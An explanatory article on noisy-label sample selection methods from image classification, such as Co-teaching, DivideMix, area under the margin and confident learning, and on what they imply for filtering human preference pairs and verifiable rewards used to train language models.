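# What noisy-label sample selection teaches about filtering preference and reward data

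## Label noise, preference data and reward signals

Sample selection is a family of methods for training machine learning models on data with some wrong labels. Developers score every training example, keep the ones whose labels look correct and discard the rest. The approach grew up in image classification, where many datasets come from the web with labels that nobody checked. Researchers there found that these filters also discard correct examples that are merely difficult, shrink rare classes and keep wrong labels that are easy to learn. Developers of language models now run similar filters over people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and over rewards that a program computes by checking an answer. How far the lessons from images carry over depends on what "wrong label" means, and in preference data it can mean several things.

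### Label noise

A classifier learns from labelled examples, such as a photograph labelled "bird". Label noise means that some of the labels are wrong. The survey *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) gives estimated shares of wrong labels for several image collections: about 8 percent for ANIMAL-10N (photographs of easily confused animals, such as wolf and coyote), 18.4 percent for Food-101N, 20 percent for WebVision and 38.5 percent for Clothing1M, whose makers took each label from a keyword in the text around a picture on a shopping site. Large neural networks can fit wrong labels as easily as correct ones, and then do worse on new images.

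The literature distinguishes three standard forms:

- Symmetric noise: every label has the same chance τ of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With c classes, each wrong class has probability τ/(c − 1).
- Class-dependent (or asymmetric) noise: the chance of an error depends on the true class. Birds become planes more often than they become cats, and a handwritten 2 becomes a 7.
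- Instance-dependent noise: the chance of an error depends on the content of the example. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write it as ρ(x), the probability that the observed label differs from the true one given the input x.

Experimenters can produce the first two with a random number generator, so they remain the usual test beds, although Li and Zhu consider neither realistic. Instance-dependent noise is harder to filter out because people tend to mislabel blurred or borderline pictures, which a model learns late even when their labels are right.

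### Preference pairs, reward models and checks

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the best-known collections, which later papers call Anthropic-HH or HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one. In sessions meant to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful one.

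A reward model turns such pairs into scores. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). The difference between the two scores in a pair is the margin:

m = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the margin into the probability that the chosen response wins:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

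Training minimises −log σ(m), averaged over the pairs. A margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. A margin of zero gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Swapping the two labels on the first pair would change its margin to −2 and its loss to 2.13. A high loss therefore means that the model's scores contradict the label, so developers can borrow image classification's small-loss criterion, which treats examples with low training loss as correctly labelled.

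A preference label has only two values, so a wrong label always swaps the preferred and rejected responses. Under symmetric noise, every pair has the same chance of a swap. Class-dependent noise rarely applies unless annotators favour one position, because the order of the responses is arbitrary. Instance-dependent noise is therefore the realistic case. Pan and colleagues treat it as typical of preference data, arguing that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement.

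In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty with weight β keeps the language model close to the version it started from. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It scores a response y to a prompt x as β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the response's probability under the model being trained and π_ref is its probability under the starting model. The margin between the two responses' scores goes into the same loss that is used to train a reward model. A filter that works on margins or losses can therefore be used with either method, and *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) applies its filter to both.

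Some tasks have a verifiable reward, which a program assigns without human judgment. The program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer, or runs tests on code, and returns pass or fail. A prompt's pass rate is the share of the model's sampled answers that pass. These rewards can still be wrong, because a reference answer may be incorrect or a test may be too lax or too strict.

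Developers can discard data at almost every step of this pipeline. Before anyone compares responses, they can drop vague or trivial prompts. At the annotation stage, Bai and colleagues left out every comparison in which the crowdworker had expressed only the weakest available preference. The original public release of HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, omits samples on which annotators strongly disagreed. Once the dataset exists, a cleaning method can score each pair and remove it or swap its labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 such methods, which compute scores using a prompted language model, reward models or rules of thumb about prompt quality. Developers can also filter during training. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, two reward models select pairs for each other in every batch. During reinforcement learning, developers can drop prompts by pass rate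 or drop individual sampled answers.

### Four things called noise

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement between annotators to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation. For filtering, it matters more whether a preference pair had a right answer at all.

Sometimes the annotator made a mistake. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) found an example in Anthropic-HH. A user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for others. The chosen reply praises board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, a hike or cooking a meal together. "Others" might mean other board games, but the chosen reply doesn't name any of those either.

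Some disagreement between annotators is real, and a filter that treats the outvoted side as noise removes minority preferences. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged every pair. After setting aside cases where the annotators recorded only ties or slight preferences, they found opposed preferences on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs to find the causes. Verbosity contributed to the disagreement in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an underspecified prompt contributed in about a fifth of each. In one pair, the prompt was to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes what such a server does and the other prints a command line and waits for input, both of which are sensible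 readings of the prompt. The paper also lists "errors" as a cause in 14 and 24 percent of the samples, respectively, but this means mistakes in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, and not careless annotation.

Annotators can also share a bias. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive a text sounded and found that this skewed how many factual errors people perceived in it. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Language model judges have biases too. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, showed three of them pairs of very similar answers in both orders. Most favoured whichever answer came first, and only GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in more than 60 percent of cases. People who share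 a bias agree with one another, so a check on agreement will not expose it. The resulting label accurately records which answer people pick but may be wrong about which answer is true, so whether it counts as noise depends on what it is supposed to record.

Some pairs are too close to call. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people marked 30.9 percent of pairs as equal when they ranked the two responses, and 40.8 percent when they rated each response separately. About 60 percent of the feedback could be inconsistent between the two formats. When an interface forces a choice on a close pair, the recorded label is nearly random. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this, since a margin near zero gives each outcome a probability near one half, and neither outcome is then an error. Some of these pairs are close because both responses are bad. *Two Minds Better Than One* gives an example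 in which a user announces their marriage to their sister and both responses offer congratulations.

The noisy-label literature assumes that every example has one true label, which some process then corrupts. In preference data, only annotators' slips fit that assumption. Ten more annotators would outvote a slip, but they would not settle a difference of taste or a near tie, and they would confirm a shared bias.

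Anyone who simulates noise has to choose among these meanings, often without saying so. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) use a gold reward model in place of human annotators and add noise to its preference labels in three ways. Flipping each label with a fixed probability simulates accidental errors. Drawing each label with probability σ(m/γ), where m is the gold margin and γ a temperature, concentrates the errors on close pairs. Adding Gaussian noise to the scores simulates an inaccurate reward model. None of the three simulates a bias that all annotators share, or two groups of people who want different things.

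### Clean ratio and coverage

Two quantities describe how well a filter works where true labels exist. The clean ratio is the share of the kept examples that are correctly labelled. Coverage is the share of all correctly labelled examples that the filter keeps. (In the vocabulary of information retrieval these are precision and recall.)

Suppose 800 of 1,000 preference pairs have correct labels and 200 have swapped ones. A lenient filter keeps 700 pairs, of which 665 are correct, so its clean ratio is 95 percent and its coverage is 83 percent. A strict filter keeps 400 pairs, of which 396 are correct, which raises the clean ratio to 99 percent but lowers coverage to just under 50 percent. Coverage within a group can be much lower than coverage overall. If 50 of the 800 correct pairs concern a rare kind of prompt and the lenient filter keeps only 10 of them, coverage in that group is 20 percent,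 but losing the other 40 lowers overall coverage by only five points.

Nobody can compute either number for real preference data. Yeh and Li name this as a limit of their own benchmark. Without ground truth, they cannot measure a cleaning method's recall or its false-positive rate (one minus coverage), so they judge each method by the models trained on the data it cleaned. Experimenters can partly solve this by swapping a known share of labels themselves, as *Two Minds Better Than One* does with 20 and 40 percent of pairs. But the original labels already contain an unknown number of errors, and artificial swaps are a good model only of slips.

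### How noisy are preference datasets?

Two people who judge the same pair of responses agree roughly 60 to 70 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues found about 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 69.00 percent of pairs when asked only about helpfulness and 66.53 percent when asked only about safety, but on 61.65 percent when asked for one overall preference. Zheng and colleagues report 63 percent agreement between human judges when ties count as a possible answer and 81 percent when only votes without ties count, so a good part of the disagreement there comes from ties. Chance agreement would be 33 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second.

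Figures like these are the source of the often-repeated claim that 20 to 40 percent of preference data is noisy. Gao and colleagues open with that claim and define a noisy preference as one that contradicts the ground truth, such as an expert's judgement. For human annotators, they cite Zheng and colleagues for a noise rate of 19 to 37 percent among crowd workers. Those numbers are disagreement rates, equal to 100 minus the agreement rates of 81 and 63 percent, and the people who disagreed were mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues describe as more skilled than average crowd workers. *Two Minds Better Than One* then cites both papers for the claim that noise corrupts 20 to 40 percent of open-source preference data.

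A disagreement rate does not determine an error rate. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers disagreed on 37 percent of pairs. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate was 37 percent. If both groups erred independently at the same rate e, they would disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of pairs, which puts e at about 24.5 percent. If every disagreement was a matter of taste, nobody erred. A shared bias, by contrast, adds errors without adding disagreement.

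Relabelling measures label noise more directly. Yeh and colleagues had three members of their laboratory rejudge 160 random pairs from Anthropic-HH, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. The majority preferred the rejected response in 25 percent of pairs and called both responses bad in another 25 percent. With 160 pairs, sampling error alone gives the first figure a range of about 18 to 32 percent, and the three relabellers agreed only moderately with one another (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When the relabellers disagreed about a pair, the team attributed the disagreement to mislabelling in only 2 percent of cases, and in nearly all the rest to subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds for the same criterion.

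Automatic estimates vary far more. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, an open-source library that flags examples whose labels conflict with a trained model's predictions, on five datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
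| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues treat these shares as estimated noise ratios and call noisy preference pervasive, though they add in a note that the flagged samples "potentially contain noisy preferences". Reward model accuracy gives good reason for that caution. If 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF were random errors, a reward model that always predicted the true preference would match only 61 percent of held-out labels. The ordinary reward model in *Two Minds Better Than One* matched 68 percent. The same reasoning gives a ceiling of 52 percent for SHP, but Gao and colleagues list a reward model that disagreed with only 26.3 percent of SHP's labels. Either the errors are so regular that a model can learn to predict them, or many of the flagged labels are not errors.

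Part of the explanation may be that Cleanlab was applied to single responses rather than pairs. The 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF are exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs that Yeh and Li count in the same dataset, which suggests that each response was entered separately, and Pan and colleagues' method does score single responses. If "chosen" was treated as "good", a mediocre reply that won only because its rival was worse would look mislabelled, even though the comparison was sound.

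A flag on a whole pair is also weak evidence of a wrong label. *Two Minds Better Than One* describes the pairs with high loss and low accuracy as "potentially difficult or noisy", and high loss alone doesn't show whether a pair is hard but correctly labeled or has its labels swapped. Yeh and Li read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 whose labels conflicted with the majority vote of six reward models. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data, so neither ranking of the two responses meant much. Others were correctly labeled, which Yeh and Li give as one reason why swapping the labels of flagged pairs made the trained model worse.

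## How sample selection picks out clean labels

In sample selection, the score for a label usually comes from a network that trains on the noisy data. This works because the network learns most correct labels before the wrong ones. With enough training it learns both, so the timing and method of scoring matter.

### Early learning and memorisation

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one. An Inception network, a standard image classifier, still reached 100 percent accuracy on its training labels. On new images it scored 9.78 percent, no better than guessing, while the same network trained on the true labels scored 85.75 percent. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2 percent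 of about a million random labels, with no tuning for the task. Zhang and colleagues also tried randomising only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, and their error on new images rose with the share of random labels. A fully trained network can therefore have near-zero loss on both correct and wrong labels, in which case its loss can't be used to tell them apart.

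But wrong labels take longer to learn. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20 and 80 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and trained networks on them. Accuracy on validation images peaked while the networks still mispredicted many of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest. Arpit and colleagues also measured the share of images so close to a decision boundary that an imperceptible change alters the prediction. That share rose steeply as the networks fitted the random labels, which suggests that fitting arbitrary exceptions takes a more complicated function than fitting common patterns.

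The fall in accuracy can be large. In *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020), an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels on half of the images peaked at 79.4 percent accuracy and ended at 57.9 percent. With random labels on 80 percent of the images, it peaked at 62.9 percent and ended at 26.1 percent. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) still cites the order of learning as an established result, and adds that networks that have memorised the same random labels make substantially different predictions on new images.

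Suppose one photograph of a bird is labelled "dog". Updates from that photograph push the network towards "dog", while updates from the correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird" for similar images. Early in training, the many correctly labelled birds outweigh the single exception, which delays memorisation of the wrong label. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes memorisation as the outcome of these opposing updates.

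A classifier's usual loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the example's label. If the network gives the photograph a probability of 0.90 for "bird" and 0.02 for "dog", the loss is 3.9 under the wrong label, "dog", and 0.1 under the right one, "bird". The small-loss criterion uses this gap. It treats examples with low loss as correctly labelled, after the network has learned the common patterns and before it has memorised the exceptions.

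By the same reasoning, we can predict where the criterion will fail. Training on other bird photographs does little to lower the loss on a correctly labelled photograph of an unusual bird, so its loss stays high too. And if four in ten bird photographs are labelled "dog", training on some of them lowers the loss on the rest, so the network learns the wrong labels early.

### Co-teaching

The best-known method built on the criterion is Co-teaching, which Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, designed for data in which up to half of the labels are wrong. It trains two networks, f and g, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Each training step goes as follows:

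1. Draw a batch of examples and compute the loss of every example under f and under g.
2. Rank the batch by its losses under f and keep the share R(T) with the lowest losses. Do the same separately with the losses under g.
3. Update g on the examples selected by f, and update f on the examples selected by g.

The kept share follows a schedule:

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T / T_k, 1)

Here T is the number of completed epochs (passes through the training data), τ is the share of examples that the method eventually discards, and T_k is the number of epochs it takes to reach that share. Han and colleagues set τ to the noise rate and T_k to 10. The share kept starts at 1 because a network that has just begun training has memorised nothing and its losses carry little information. It falls to 1 minus the noise rate before the network has time to memorise the wrong labels.

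In a batch of 100 examples from a dataset with 20 percent noise, about 20 labels are wrong. Both networks train on all 100 examples in the first epoch, on 90 after five epochs, and on 80 from the tenth epoch on. If exactly 20 labels are wrong, the 80 examples with the lowest losses under f might include 4 of them. Network g trains on those 80, while f trains on the 80 that g selected, which may include different errors. The clean ratio of f's selection is 95 percent, because 76 of its 80 labels are correct, and its coverage is also 95 percent, because it includes 76 of the batch's 80 correct labels. The two figures are equal because the method keeps exactly as many examples as there are correct labels, so for each wrong label it keeps, it leaves out a correct one.

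The number of wrong labels varies from batch to batch, with a standard deviation of 4 in a batch of 100. If a batch has 26 wrong labels, at least 6 of the 80 kept examples have wrong labels, however good the ranking is. The 20 discarded examples contribute nothing to the update, but they return in the next epoch with new losses and can be kept then.

The networks exchange selections because a network that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. If it keeps a wrong label and trains on it, the loss on that label falls, which makes the network more likely to keep it next time. Two networks with different starting weights make partly different mistakes, so one may reject a wrong label that the other keeps.

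Han and colleagues compared Co-teaching with ordinary training and several other methods on CIFAR-10 with artificial label noise. The table gives accuracy on new images, averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs. In pair noise, all mislabeled images from one class get the same wrong label. F-correction estimates how often each class is mislabeled as each other class and adjusts the loss accordingly. The version of MentorNet tested here uses a single network that selects its own low-loss examples.

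| Noise | Ordinary training | F-correction | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 76.25% | 84.55% | 80.76% | 82.32% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 48.87% | 59.83% | 71.10% | 74.02% |
| Pair, 45% | 49.50% | 6.61% | 58.14% | 72.62% |

Co-teaching was clearly the best method under heavy noise and came second to F-correction under light noise. These results are now mainly of historical interest. Two years later, Pleiss and colleagues reran Co-teaching on a different network, ResNet-32. It reached 88.8 percent accuracy with 20 percent uniform noise but only 19.3 percent with 80 percent noise, barely above the 16.6 percent from ordinary training.

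How much of the gain comes from the exchange is uncertain. Co-teaching beat MentorNet by 1.6 to 14.5 points, but the two methods differ in more than the exchange. DivideMix also trains two networks that select examples for each other. Li and colleagues compared a single network trained this way with one that selected its own examples. Training with a partner added 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent noise. The largest gain was 2.2 points, on CIFAR-100 with 90 percent noise. Averaging the two trained networks' predictions often helped more than the exchange.

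The kept share matters a great deal. On MNIST with 50 percent symmetric noise, Han and colleagues got these results by varying τ:

| Share discarded | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| 25% | 75.89% |
| 37.5% | 82.00% |
| 50% (the noise rate) | 91.32% |
| 62.5% | 98.62% |
| 75% | 79.43% |

Discarding a larger share of examples than the noise rate helped because the ranking is imperfect, and a stricter cut removes more of the wrong labels it missed. Losing some correct labels probably does little harm on MNIST, where many images of the same digit look alike. When 75 percent of the examples were discarded, the harm from losing data outweighed the benefit of cleaner labels.

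Selecting samples this way therefore requires knowing the noise rate, at least roughly. Han and colleagues treated it as known in their experiments and suggested estimating it from a validation set when it isn't. For preference data, existing estimates of the noise rate differ too much to establish what it is.

### DivideMix: a mixture fitted to the losses

DivideMix estimates the share of examples to keep instead of using a fixed one. At the start of each epoch, it computes the loss of every training example and fits two bell curves (a Gaussian mixture) to the distribution of losses. The curve with the lower mean should cover the correct labels, and the other should cover the wrong ones. The fit gives each example a probability w that its loss belongs to the lower-mean curve, and examples with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels. Each network trains on the split computed from the other network's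 losses, as in Co-teaching.

The method discards the remaining labels but keeps the images. It treats them as unlabelled data, which is the setting of semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on labelled and unlabelled examples together. The averaged predictions of both networks supply a guessed label for each unlabelled image. The method also softens the labels it trusts. If y is the given label and p is the network's own prediction, the new target is

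ȳ = w · y + (1 − w) · p

Suppose an image is labelled "dog", w is 0.8 and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.3. The target for "dog" becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. Finally, the method blends random pairs of images and their targets, which makes it harder for the network to memorise any one of them.

When half of the CIFAR-10 images had random labels, DivideMix ended training at 94.4 percent accuracy, compared with 57.9 percent for ordinary training. When 80 percent had random labels, the figures were 92.9 and 26.1 percent. The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, whose label errors come from real shopping sites, with 74.76 percent for DivideMix and 69.21 percent for ordinary training.

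Class-dependent noise initially caused a problem for DivideMix, which begins with a warm-up period of ordinary training on all the data because an untrained network's losses are uninformative. When 40 percent of the labels in the affected classes were changed to a similar class, such as deer to horse, the network learned the errors during the warm-up. Most examples then had a loss near zero, so the curves no longer had two groups to fit. Adding a penalty on confident predictions during the warm-up spread the losses out again, and DivideMix finished with 92.1 percent accuracy, against 72.3 percent for ordinary training.

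DivideMix combines selection with several other techniques, so its results do not show how good the selection is. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, ran a comparison that comes closer to separating the two. They selected examples by their average loss over training, then trained one model on the selected examples alone and another with the discarded images added as unlabelled data:

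| Data | Discarded images left out | Discarded images reused |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% uniform noise | 93.23% | 93.59% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform noise | 87.93% | 93.27% |
| CIFAR-10, 70% uniform noise | 82.08% | 91.31% |
| WebVision | 65.64% | 66.56% |

Reuse added about nine points under the heaviest of these artificial noise levels but only about one point on WebVision, where roughly 20 percent of the labels are wrong. Even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of reuse, because the second model also weighted and blended the selected examples.

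The combination nevertheless became the standard approach. In their 2024 survey, Li and Zhu credit the state-of-the-art results in image classification to methods that add semi-supervised learning and contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent altered copies of an image similarly. Simply discarding suspect examples is still the usual practice with preference data, but for images it was by then an older and weaker technique.

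### Area under the margin

A loss taken at one moment is a noisy score. Pleiss and colleagues average over training instead, and they use margins. In classification, the margin of an example is the network's raw score for the given label minus its highest raw score for any other label:

M_t(x, y) = z_y(x) − max over i ≠ y of z_i(x)

Here z_i(x) is the score for class i after epoch t, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. A negative margin means that the network prefers another class. The area under the margin (AUM) is the average over T epochs:

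AUM(x, y) = (1/T) · Σ_t M_t(x, y)

If the two responses of a preference pair are treated as the two classes, M is simply the margin of the pair.

The mislabelled bird's margin is strongly negative for most of training and turns positive only once the network has memorised it, so its average stays low. In an example from CIFAR-10, the margins of one correct and one wrong label crossed several times during training, but their running averages separated after the first few epochs. Gui and colleagues found the same advantage in averaging losses over training.

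Pleiss and colleagues set the method's cut-off without knowing the noise rate. They add a fake class and move a random sample of training images into it. With 45,000 images and ten real classes, about 4,090 images go into the fake class. Nothing connects these images to their new label, so the network can fit them only by memorising them, and their AUM values show what to expect from mislabelled examples in this dataset. The method treats any other example as mislabelled if its AUM is at or below the 99th percentile of the fake class. Training stops before the first cut in the learning rate, since the network would otherwise go on to memorise the difficult examples. A second run puts a different random sample in the fake class, so that the images placed there in the first run can also be checked.

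On CIFAR-10 with 20 percent uniform noise, a network trained on the examples that survived this filter had an error of 9.8 percent on new images, compared with 11.2 percent for Co-teaching and 9.0 percent for a network trained on only the correct labels. On CIFAR-100 with the same noise, the filtered data did slightly better than the correct labels alone, with an error of 34.5 against 35.5 percent. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that the filter also removed images that were already ambiguous or mislabelled in the original dataset. Consistent with this, removing 13 percent of CIFAR-100 with no artificial noise reduced the error from 33.0 to 31.8 percent. On ImageNet, where the filter removed only 2.7 percent of the data, the error rose slightly, from 24.2 to 24.4 percent.

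The method barely helps when labelling errors follow a pattern. Pleiss and colleagues changed 40 percent of the labels in each CIFAR-10 class to the next class. Training on the filtered data gave an error of 41.3 percent, compared with 43.7 percent without filtering and 10.8 percent with only the correct labels. If 40 percent of birds are labelled "dog", the network learns to give every bird a probability of about 0.4 for "dog". This is far more than it gives the fake class, which holds about one image in eleven, so most of the mislabelled birds score above the cut-off and stay in the data. Pleiss and colleagues expect such noise to be uncommon in practice. In preference data, a bias that many annotators share could produce similar noise.

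### Confident learning

Confident learning avoids memorisation differently, by scoring each label with a network that has never trained on it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, split the data into four parts, train a network on three and predict the classes of the fourth, and repeat this until all four parts have predictions. Cleanlab, the library that produced the noise estimates for preference datasets discussed above, implements their method.

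The next step sets a threshold for each class. For class j, it is the average probability of j among the examples that carry the label j:

t_j = average of p(j | x) over all x labelled j

An example with label i counts as a probable member of class j if its probability for j reaches the threshold t_j. If it reaches the thresholds of several classes, it is assigned to the one with the highest probability. The counts go into a table called the confident joint, with one row for each given label and one column for each probable true class. Entries on the diagonal count labels that are probably correct, and the other entries count probable errors.

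Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "fox". A picture labeled "fox" with a probability of 0.85 for "dog" counts as a mislabeled dog. A picture labeled "fox" with probabilities of 0.55 for "dog" and 0.40 for "fox" reaches neither threshold, so it does not count as an error. A simpler rule that compares the label with the most probable class would flag it. The thresholds also adjust for a network that is overconfident about one class, because that class then has a higher threshold.

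A developer can remove the examples that fall outside the table's diagonal. Alternatively, the developer can use the table to estimate how many errors each class contains, then remove that many examples from the class, starting with those whose given label has the lowest predicted probability. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that the method finds every label error exactly under three conditions. Labeling errors must depend only on the true class, examples of a class must receive that class's label at a higher rate than examples of any other class do, and errors in the predicted probabilities must not move any example across a threshold.

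Flags on real datasets are much less reliable. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ran confident learning on ten well-known datasets and showed each flagged example to five crowdworkers. The workers could choose the given label, the method's suggested label, both or neither. A flag counted as confirmed if fewer than three of the five supported the given label. On average across the datasets, 51 percent of the flags were confirmed.

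| Dataset | Flags checked | Given label not upheld | Majority for the suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 (20%) | 18 (7%) |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 (54%) | 1,428 (26%) |
| IMDB | 1,310 | 725 (55%) | 173 (13%) |
| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 732 (73%) | 302 (30%) |

The last column is more informative, because annotators may fail to uphold a label without agreeing on another. IMDB is the closest of these datasets to preference data because it consists of text with two possible labels, in this case positive or negative film reviews. A majority chose the opposite label for only 13 percent of the flagged reviews, and neither label won a majority for another 42 percent. If flags on preference data behave similarly, many mark ambiguous cases and comparatively few mark swapped labels, but the proportions could be quite different.

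Some of the rejected flags were for unusual examples, such as a photo of a runway, taken from inside an aircraft and labelled "airplane". Held-out predictions prevent the network from memorising a wrong label, but they do not help it recognise a correct label when the example looks unlike the rest of its class.

### When the small-loss criterion is justified

Early learning explains why low loss might indicate a correct label. Gui and colleagues prove when it does for an idealised network. They assume class-dependent noise, meaning that the probability T_ij that an example of true class i carries the label j depends on nothing else about the example. Symmetric noise is a special case.

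The proof begins with the fact that the average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's predicted probabilities match the actual label frequencies. Images of class i carry label k with frequency T_ik, so the ideal network assigns label k a probability of T_ik on every image of class i. Its loss on such an image with label k is therefore −log T_ik.

Now compare two images that both carry the label "dog". One shows a dog and has a loss of −log T_dog,dog. The other shows a cat and has a loss of −log T_cat,dog. The correct label has the lower loss if dogs receive the label "dog" more often than cats do. The general condition is that, for every class i and every other class j,

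T_ii > T_ij and T_ii > T_ji

The first inequality means that the correct label is the most common one among images of class i, so the ideal network predicts the true class despite the noise. The second means that images of class i receive the label i at a higher rate than images of any other class do, so among examples with the same label, every correctly labeled one has a lower loss than every mislabeled one.

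The result says nothing about examples with different labels, and there the order can be wrong. Suppose that 90 percent of dogs carry the correct label, that 45 percent of cats carry the label "dog", and that only 40 percent of lynxes carry the correct label, with the rest spread evenly over many classes. The ideal losses are:

| True class | Label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Dog | 0.11 |
| Cat | Dog | 0.80 |
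| Lynx | Lynx | 0.92 |

Among examples labelled "dog", ranking by loss correctly puts the real dogs ahead of the mislabelled cats. A single ranking of the whole dataset would keep those mislabelled cats before the correctly labelled lynxes. This is the argument for comparing losses only within a class, which is also one way to avoid discarding rare classes.

Gui and colleagues tested ranking examples by average loss within each class, rather than across the whole dataset. They used CIFAR-10 with errors only between similar classes, such as truck to automobile, so some classes had many errors and others none. With a noise parameter of 40 percent, ranking within each class raised the clean ratio from 91.98 to 94.96 percent. Under uniform noise, where every class has the same error rate, ranking within each class made almost no difference.

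A real network only approximates the ideal one. If its probabilities are off by at most ε, the order of two examples with label i is still certain to be right as long as

ε < ½ · (T_ii − T_ji)

where j is the true class of the wrongly labelled example. The margin for error thus depends on how the wrong labels are distributed, and not only on how many there are. If every CIFAR-10 label has a 50 percent chance of being redrawn at random from all ten classes, 45 percent of the labels end up wrong. T_ii is then 0.55 and each T_ji is 0.05, so the network can be off by up to 0.25. If 40 percent of each class moves to the next class, fewer labels are wrong, but the network can be off by only 0.1. The clean ratios that Gui and colleagues measured for Co-teaching fit this: 92.25 percent in the first case and 81.36 percent in the second. When they moved half or more of each class to the next one, which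 violates the condition, many wrong labels had lower losses than correct ones.

The proof does not cover instance-dependent noise, the realistic case for preference data, and Gui and colleagues leave it to future work. The same reasoning can be extended to this case for preference pairs, which have only two possible labels. An ideal network would give the wrong label of pair x a probability of ρ(x), the pair's error rate, and the correct label a probability of 1 − ρ(x). If ρ(x) is below one half for every pair, every correct label has a loss below log 2, or 0.69, and every wrong label has a loss above it. The criterion then works even though error rates differ between pairs. On pairs that most annotators get wrong, ρ(x) is above one half and the order reverses, so the filter keeps the errors and discards the correct labels. On close pairs, where ρ(x) is just under one half, a small error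 in the network's probabilities can put a label's loss on the wrong side of log 2.

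## Why selection discards hard but correct examples

A hard but correct example has the right label, but the model being trained learns it late or not at all, either because there are few similar examples or because it resembles examples of another class. Midway through training, its loss can be as high as that of a mislabelled example, so a filter that uses only the loss treats the two alike.

Selection can also exclude a hard but correct example permanently. If a network never trains on an image of an unusual bird, its loss on that image may stay high, and the filter then rejects the image again in the next epoch. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives two explanations for a high loss: the label is wrong, or the example belongs to an underrepresented group and the filter has not selected it yet.

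Suppose a dataset has 700 easy correct examples, 100 hard correct examples and 200 mislabelled ones. The easy examples have the lowest losses, and the hard and mislabelled examples have the same distribution of losses. A filter that keeps the 800 examples with the lowest loss takes all 700 easy ones and 100 of the other 300. A third of those 300 are hard but correct, so the filter keeps about 33 hard examples and 67 mislabelled ones.

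| Examples kept | Hard examples kept | Clean ratio | Coverage | Coverage of hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 800 | 33 | 92% | 92% | 33% |
| 900 | 67 | 85% | 96% | 67% |

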